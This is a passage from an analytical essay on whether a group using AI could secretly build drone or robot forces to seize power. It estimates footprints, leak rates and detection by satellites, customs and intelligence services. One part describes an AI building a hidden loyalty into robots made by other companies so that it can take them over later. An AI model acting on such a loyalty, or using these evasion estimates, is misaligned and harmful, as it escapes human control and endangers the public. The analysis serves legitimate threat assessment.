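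The formula also has a flaw, which shows in the table. It cannot give a chance of exposure above 63 per cent in the first year, however many people know the secret, so the two largest groups have the same 95 per cent chance at the higher leak rate. A group of 3,700 would have more than three expected leaks a year at that rate, so its chance of keeping the secret for three years should be close to zero.

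Critics, including the science writer Martin Robbins in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, found other errors. For example, the original model used the current number of conspirators for all past years, so the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could fall as members died. Chris Bauch, the paper's handling editor at PLOS ONE, replied in the journal's *Reader Comments* (2016) that this error made the estimates cautious and should not change the conclusions, although someone should check. Robbins answered that if a major error leaves the conclusion unchanged, the method itself is doubtful.

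Grimes used data from three exposed secrets, so his sample could not include any that stayed hidden. His headcounts are guesses that include many people who would not need to know the secret. His formula also covers only leaks from inside, so it leaves out police work, customs checks and neighbours who complain about fumes.

In Davidson's secret route, robots would reduce N to the number of people who control them. At the model's lowest rate, a plot with 30 members would be about 120 times less likely to leak than one with 3,700. The formula would still not count suppliers, landlords and drivers.

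### Estimates for hidden AI projects

Researchers have recently estimated how many chips a government could hide, because an international agreement to slow AI development would need each side to find the other's secret data centres. These estimates give another way to judge how much a determined group could hide.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed estimate of how much AI computing power could be hidden, as part of its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. It estimated that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A supplement, quoted by a reader under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80 per cent confidence that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power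 without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The team says that its members had different intuitions and that it remains very uncertain.

Luisa Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, add that about 99 per cent of this computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare. These are all estimates of how much would stay hidden, not of the chance that someone would discover a secret project.

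In the scenario, the hidden remainder does little harm, because a project with 1.5 per cent of a country's computing power would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Hiding the same share of drone production would be much more dangerous. If Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, as Zelensky says, 1.5 per cent of them is 150,000, or fifteen times the force Davidson had in mind. Chips are also easier to track than drones, because only a few factories in the world can make the advanced ones, whereas Ukraine alone has more than 160 companies making FPVs.

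*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Public information doesn't make up for this. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when smaller projects become dangerous, finding hidden capacity will be the first part of any agreement to become unworkable.

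Drone plants would fall below a 10-megawatt detection threshold. By the earlier working figures, the workshop for 10,000 drones draws about a three-hundredth of that, and even Alabuga averaged only about 6 megawatts in August 2025. Drone plants also don't need the distinctive cooling equipment that data centres have on the roof or beside the building. Human sources therefore matter more for finding drone plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as highly feasible and available within a year.

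One study does attempt a probability of discovery, although for nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses an index, RAI, for how far detection technology is ahead of the technology that helps a secret programme. The chance of detection is

Pr(D) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.4 × RAI))

When neither side is ahead, RAI is zero and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. The chance reaches 90 per cent at an RAI of 5.5. The 50 per cent is an assumption in the formula, not an estimate from past cases. The model takes its 90 per cent target from IAEA safeguards, which mainly concern material missing from sites that inspectors already visit. Finding an undeclared site is harder, so 90 per cent is probably too optimistic for a secret factory.

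### The cases nobody counts

Historians can't count secret weapons workshops that were never found. If a country had ten and the police found three, historians would know only of those three, and might conclude that such workshops are always found.

The same gap affects research on conspiracies. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, a philosophical critique of work such as Grimes's, argues that nobody has shown that conspiracies tend to fail, partly because it is hard to know how many succeed. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, describes how organisations underestimate spies in their own ranks because they treat a lack of evidence as proof that there are none, even though the most capable insiders may never be found.

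Many secret projects also reveal themselves eventually, which obscures how well they had stayed hidden until then. Spiderweb became public because Ukraine launched the drones. If Ukraine had cancelled the attack in May 2025 and quietly removed them, it might have kept the operation secret for decades. Aum's failed attacks of 1990 became known only because later investigations exposed the whole group.

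A different bias makes intelligence services look worse than they are. An agency that stops a plot early often keeps quiet to protect its source, so some of its successes remain unknown to the public. Dramatic cases are also overrepresented in the public record, and the four described here are famous partly because they went so far.

Intelligence services have also reported weapons programmes that did not exist. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but after the invasion inspectors found no such stockpiles or programme. Human sources can produce false alarms, just as satellite searches do. One of the best-known sources on Iraq, a defector codenamed Curveball, had made up his account of mobile weapons laboratories.

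## Three hypothetical forces compared with what can be detected

Evidence from factories, trade records and past secret projects is enough for a rough estimate of three forces. The smallest, for seizing a capital, would need 10,000 small drones, produced once. A bombardment force would need about 5,000 long-range drones a month for a year, or 60,000 in all, which is a little below the rate at which Russia used them against Ukraine in November 2026. A force to police 5 million people would need about 100,000 armed ground robots, if each replaced one soldier.

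### The three footprints

The central values use output that real plants have achieved, where such figures exist. The low and high values come from the most and least efficient plants or methods.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) give new figures for the floor space and gearboxes that ground robots need. They estimate that Agility's Oregon plant, planned for 10,000 humanoids a year, now makes 150 to 500. At 500, the plant uses 13 square metres of floor for each robot it makes in a year, compared with 3.6 at Unitree. The report also says that a humanoid has about six planetary reducers, which are gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for the force a joint needs, and that the world makes about 3 million of these a year.

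| Force and input | Low | Central | High | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones: floor, m² | 90 | 1,000 | 3,700 | One line like Vyrii's; 10,000 × 0.1; 10,000 × 0.37 (Neros's new building) |
| Electricity, kWh | 4,500 | 200,000 | 740,000 | Floor × 200, for three months in the low case and a year in the others |
| Workers | 9 | 20 | 40 | Vyrii's line; the same line plus testers and buyers (a judgement); 10,000 ÷ 250 days at one drone each a day |
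| Parts: magnets, t | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40,000 motors × 5 g; 10,000 drones × 50 g; 40,000 motors × 15 g. All cases add 10 t of explosive |
| Money | $5m | $37m | $71m | 10,000 × $500, $3,700 or $7,100 |
| Months | 5 | 17 | 28 | 5 in all; 5 to reach the rate + 12; 16 + 12 |
| Long-range drones: floor, m² | 160,000 | 330,000 | 470,000 | 60,000 × 2.7 or 5.5 (Fire Point) or 7.8 (Alabuga) |
| Electricity, million kWh | 32 | 66 | 94 | Floor × 200 |
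| Workers | 3,000 | 6,100 | 37,000 | 164 drones a day × 18.5, 37 or 225 |
| Parts: explosive, t | 3,000 | 4,200 | 5,400 | 60,000 × 50, 70 or 90 kg. All cases add 60,000 engines |
| Money | $3.3bn | $4.2bn | $4.8bn | 60,000 × $55,000, $70,000 or $80,000 |
| Months | 22 | 42 | 49 | 10, 30 or 37 to reach the rate + 12 |
| Ground robots: floor, m² | 63,000 | 360,000 | 1.3 million | 100,000 × 0.63 (robot dogs), 3.6 (Unitree's humanoids) or 13 (Agility now) |
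| Electricity, million kWh | 13 | 72 | 260 | Floor × 200 |
| Workers | 1,600 | 5,000 | 8,300 | Unitree's rate; Agility's plan of 500 staff for 10,000 robots; the same staff making 6,000 |
| Parts: planetary reducers | 400,000 | 600,000 | over 600,000 | 4 in each dog; 6 in each humanoid; more if the hands are complex |
| Money | $0.45bn | $2.5bn | $15bn | 100,000 × $4,500, $25,000 or $150,000 |
| Months | 18 | 36 | over 48 | 6, 24 or more than 36 to open the plant + 12 |

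Some of the low values are too low for a group that starts from nothing. The 22 months for long-range drones assume that the plant makes 5,000 a month as soon as regular production begins, but Alabuga took until 2025 to reach about 2,700. Agility probably makes few robots because it has few orders, so 1.3 million square metres is too high for a group that wants every robot it can get. Basing the robots' electricity figures on Unitree's actual use would halve them. The money rows mostly show prices, and those for the robots leave out weapons.

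The floor space and worker figures are for a one-year production run, except in the low case for small drones. A two-year run would halve both but give others another year to notice.

### What observers could notice

The next table compares the central values with what observers have been able to detect. "Below" means the observer would have trouble picking out something of that size. "Near" means the observer would probably notice it but could not tell its purpose without a tip or an inspection. "Above" means the observer has caught something comparable, or the purchase has no innocent explanation. The row on workers assumes that one person in a thousand reports the plot each year, which is a guess.

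| Input and observer | 10,000 small drones | 60,000 long-range drones | 100,000 ground robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: satellites | Below. An eighth of the smallest site that IARPA's SMART programme counted | Near. Larger than Alabuga in 2025, but the public identification of Alabuga started with a tip | Near. Easy to see, but it looks like an electronics plant |
| Electricity: satellites and grid companies | Below. 23 kilowatts | Below. 7.5 megawatts, ordinary for a plant this big | Below. 8 megawatts, also ordinary |
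| Workers: intelligence services | Below. A 2 per cent chance of a leak each year | Above. About six leaks a year | Near. Five leaks a year if staff know the purpose, few if they think the robots are for sale |
| Parts: customs and regulators | Near. The motors disappear in normal trade, but the explosive needs a licence | Above. No civilian buyer wants 60,000 such engines or 4,200 t of military explosive | Near. A fifth of world output of planetary reducers, but a robot maker has a reason to buy them |
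| Money: banks and tax authorities | Below. The budget of a start-up | Above. $4.2 billion spent in a year with no sales | Near. Plausible for a robot company until auditors ask where the robots went |
| Time: intelligence services | Below. 17 months, about as long as Spiderweb stayed hidden | Above. 42 months, longer than Fordow stayed secret | Near. 36 months, but the work looks legal |

Using the low or high values instead of the central ones changes few of these marks. A workshop of 3,700 square metres is still less than half the size of SMART's smallest sites, and 3,000 workers would still produce about three leaks a year. The marks for time are the weakest, because a project's length alone doesn't reveal it. Aum Shinrikyo worked on weapons for about five years before the police raided it.

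### Factories without workers

If robots did all the work, as in Davidson's secret route, payrolls, recruitment and dormitories would disappear, and the leaks expected from the long-range plant would fall from six a year to almost none. The small workshop would gain much less, because its 20 staff were already unlikely to talk. Automation would therefore help most with the long-range force, which its engines and explosives would probably expose anyway. Deliveries, roofs and test flights could also still be detected.

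Even partial automation would make leaks less frequent. If machines did 19 tasks in 20, the long-range plant would need about 300 people, and the expected number of leaks would fall to about one every three years.

The group would also have to get the robots. Humanoids now work 8 to 12 hours a day before charging, so replacing 6,100 people on 40-hour weeks would take roughly 2,900 to 4,400 of them, about as many as Unitree ships in a quarter. Industrial arms would attract less attention, since 6,000 would be about 1 per cent of the 570,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate are made worldwide each year.

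*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the best reason to think that robot arms would be enough. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Binder thinks an AI that could do any remote job could operate such machines too.

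Others doubt that intelligence is the only thing missing. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that most forecasts of a robot boom assume superintelligent AI will "solve robotics" without specifying what it would have to solve. Epoch AI describes today's industrial robots as narrow, such as an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. None of the drone or robot plants used in this estimate runs without people, and Anduril chose to start its Fury line without robots. A group that wanted an unstaffed weapons factory would have to build the first one in secret.

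### Many sites instead of one

Spreading production across more sites would reduce the size of each roof, the power each building draws and the damage that one raid could do. At Fire Point's average of 4,000 square metres per site, the long-range force would need about 82 sites and the ground robots about 90. This would mean more landlords, more deliveries and more duplicated equipment. The long-range force would still need 4,200 tonnes of explosive and 60,000 engines.

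If each site has a 2 per cent chance of discovery a year, as guessed earlier from Russian strikes, the chance that all 82 would stay hidden is 19 per cent for one year (0.98^82) and about 0.3 per cent for 42 months. A government searching its own territory would probably find more than Russia does.

For the small force, dispersal would do more harm than good. At the same discovery rate, a single workshop would have a 98 per cent chance of going undiscovered for a year, while 15 workshops would have a 74 per cent chance of all doing so.

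### Breakout from a legal factory

A company that makes drones or robots legally doesn't need to hide what it is building, but it has to arm itself before anyone can stop it. Davidson thought a company with a large industrial base could convert to military production "within a few months", but the fastest recorded conversions took longer.

| Plant or industry | What changed | Time |
|---|---|---|
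| US car plants in general | Full change of assembly line | 6 to 10 months |
| Ford, Louisville | Petrol to electric vehicles, on 3 million square feet | 8 to 10 months |
| Tesla, Shanghai | Bare ground to trial production of cars | 8 months |
| Alabuga, 2022–23 | Halls begun for another project to regular drone production | 10 months |
| Anduril, Ohio, 2025–26 | Public announcement to the start of aircraft production in an existing building | 14 months |
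| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | Almost nothing to a full industry | 4 years |

The car and rubber figures come from Denain and Rivière, who also compared how fast output grew before and after wars created sudden demand. American production of fighter aircraft went from growing 1.25 times a year to 2.8 times, and Soviet tank production from 1.32 to 1.91 times. American and European production of artillery shells had barely been growing, but since 2022 it has grown about 1.7 times a year. Growth of 2.8 times a year is nearly eightfold in two years. That is roughly in line with a guess by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment under *How quickly could robots scale up*, that American output of combat aircraft rose tenfold in one to two years and then doubled annually.

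A company that already makes the right machine has much less to do than these plants, which had to change what they made. Neros would need about eight weeks to make 10,000 drones at its August 2026 rate of 1,200 a week. At that rate, 60,000 drones would take almost a year, even if Neros made the right kind. Unitree would need about six years to make 100,000 humanoids at its latest quarterly rate. Breakout within weeks is therefore realistic for the small force, but the larger forces would need either much bigger factories or a large stock of machines already built.

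The existing stock of ground robots is a bigger worry than new production. A company with 100,000 robots working in its own warehouses would need only weapons and new software to make them an army, and neither requires a new production line.

Some signs would remain. A weapons maker that kept its drones would miss deliveries, and its customer would notice. A company that built more than its customers had ordered could still deliver on time, but a count of finished machines would reveal the surplus. Explosives and guns would still need licences, although a defence contractor may already have them. The warning would come when the force was nearly ready, so it would help only if officials had already decided who would act on it.

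Officials might also choose not to act. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that the company could ally with a president, who could decline to enforce the laws against private weapons. Davidson agreed, and added that the company could insist that it made general-purpose robots and was no military threat. For this reason, Forethought recommends oversight by several bodies, so that neither a private company nor a small group of officials can pursue powerful AI-enabled weapons research alone.

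Davidson also described a route in which the group needs no factory of its own. If its AI designed or controlled robots that other companies made, the AI could build in a hidden loyalty and take them over later. Customers would pay for the whole factory base, and only a check of the software, not satellite images or customs records, could reveal the hidden loyalty.

### Robots that build robots

A factory whose robots make more robots could in principle grow from a small start. Forethought uses "industrial explosion" for the broader process of automated industry building more automated industry faster and faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill divide this process into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then fully automated factories copy themselves, and eventually machines build products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill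 also discuss a case for output doubling every week, and the limits that natural resources would set.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, makes a less extreme estimate based on what robots could earn. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and earns a 200 per cent annual return pays for itself in under six months, so if the owners spent the income on more robots, the number would double in months. The paper treats this as a soft lower bound on growth, because outside investors would add their own money. Binder similarly calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. At the 8 to 12 hours a day that humanoids can manage now, it would take 12 to 18 weeks, even if the robot worked as well as a person.

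Binder's main estimate uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other to calculate how fast the whole system could expand if robots replaced the workers and industry reinvested everything it made. The estimate doesn't depend on the price of a robot. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double, because there are few autonomous robots now.

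The next table shows how long a group would take to grow from a small number of robots to 100,000 at different speeds.

| Robots at the start | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 years | 5 years | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 7 weeks |
| 10,000 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 3 weeks |

If its robots doubled once a year, a secret group with 100 robots would be slower than an ordinary factory with human workers. If they doubled every week, the other calculations would be irrelevant, but no industrial machine has come close to that speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives fruit flies as its example of something that copies itself this quickly. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, a discussion of Forethought's 2025 paper on the subject, suggests engineering robots from living tissue, which would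 not depend on worldwide supply chains. Such machines, like Davidson's nanobots, would have no factories to measure. Another commenter, David Manheim, disputes the paper's assumptions about worker productivity.

Robots also wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives a condition for growth that takes this into account:

P = (r ÷ δ) × exp(K × a)

Here r is the rate at which each robot adds new robots, δ is the rate at which robots retire, a is the number of robots relative to a reference level, and K measures how much having more robots helps or hinders production. The number of robots grows only if P is above 1. If K is zero, this means each robot must build more than one new robot before it wears out.

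Unitree's accounts allow a rough test. In 2025 a humanoid cost it about 67,000 yuan to make. If all of that money paid for labour somewhere in the supply chain, at 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year per worker, one worker could make 1.5 to 4.5 humanoids a year. A robot that lasted a year and did as much work as a person would be above the threshold of one. A robot that did a quarter as much work would make 0.4 to 1.1, mostly below the threshold. Better AI could raise robots above it, but so could better joints and batteries.

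Lee, interviewed with Cotra, objected that a robot would not be economically viable if it had to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow had failed. If owners scrapped such robots instead of repairing them, they would need 52 replacements a year for each robot in use to keep the numbers level.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) concludes that if growth requires certain physical tasks that no amount of computing power can automate, people would still have to do them. Binder replies that if humans had to do one task in 20, production could still grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That would be enough growth for a secret force, though some people would have to know about the factory.

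Companies' forecasts give another reason for caution. Tesla planned to make 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, but by Counterpoint's count it shipped fewer than 800 in the third quarter of 2026. CNMRA reports that Figure raised its production from one robot a day to one an hour in 120 days, a 24-fold increase. But Figure expected to make only about 55 a week, about eight times the old rate, so the hourly rate must apply only while the line is running.

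Even with self-copying robots, the factory base could still be detected. The group would leave purchase records if it bought its steel, chips and reducers, and making everything itself would require mines, smelters and power stations, which satellites can see.

A secret force would become harder to notice as legal production grows. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, even without robots that build robots. The force's 100,000 robots would then equal 3 to 7 per cent of one year's output. On current plans, production of planetary reducers could quadruple by then, which would cut the force's share from 20 per cent to 5.

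In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd uses the rule that costs fall about 20 per cent each time production doubles. Ten doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000, and the cost of the whole force to $1.1 billion.

### The two arguments, force by force

The sceptics' argument fails for the workshop that makes 10,000 small drones, because its 1,000 square metres and 20 people are too little for any observer to notice without a tip. Even 60,000 FPVs, the top of the range for seizing a capital, would need only about 6,000 square metres if made over a year. A better objection is that the group would need 10 tonnes of explosive, which regulators control, and software that can fly the drones and fight without pilots, which nobody has demonstrated. There might also be too few drones. Watching one place around the clock takes seven FPVs, so 10,000 could watch about 1,400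 places, with none left to fight. Davidson could answer that coups succeed by convincing people that resistance is pointless, which doesn't require watching every place.

The sceptics are right about the long-range force. The engines, the explosive and several thousand workers would each be enough to start an investigation. Davidson's best reply would be that AI could remove the need for workers and design an engine the group could make itself, as Fire Point has started to do. But the group would still need thousands of tonnes of explosive, and no drone bombardment has yet made a government give up power.

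Nobody could hide a 360,000-square-metre plant for the ground robots, but in Davidson's open route nobody needs to. Sceptics can still object that guns, ammunition and 100,000 unsold robots would be hard to explain, and that today's robots can't police a city without thousands of operators. This objection weakens as robots improve, and it fails if the robots belong to other people but secretly obey the group.

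### The number that matters most

The number of machines changes the result more than any other input. The floor space needed to build 10,000 small drones varies by a factor of about 40 between the low and high cases, but satellites would miss the workshop in every case. If the group needed 10 million drones, it would need a plant of a million square metres. With one kilogram of explosive each, those drones would carry 10,000 tonnes, as much as Poland's Nitro-Chem produces in a year.

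The same is true of ground robots. If most soldiers and police refused to serve the new rulers, controlling 5 million people would take 100,000 robots, but controlling the United States would take 6.8 million. Building 6.8 million robots in a year would take about 24 million square metres of factory floor, about 200 times the area of Alabuga's four assembly halls. It would also take almost 14 years of the world's current output of planetary reducers. Even if each robot needed only a tenth of the floor space, the plant would still be 20 times as large as those halls.
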